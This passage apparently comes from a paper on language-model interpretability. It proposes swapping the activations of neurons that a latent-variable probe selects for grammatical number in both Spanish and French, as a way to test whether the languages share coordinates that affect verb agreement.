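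None of these six studies changed the neurons that the latent-variable probe selected, which could test the claim about neurons more directly. One could take the neurons on both the Spanish and the French lists for number, swap their activations between singular and plural sentences, and compare the effect with that of swapping equally informative neurons on only one list. If the languages share coordinates that the model uses, swapping the neurons on both lists should change the verb in both languages, while swapping the others should mainly affect one.
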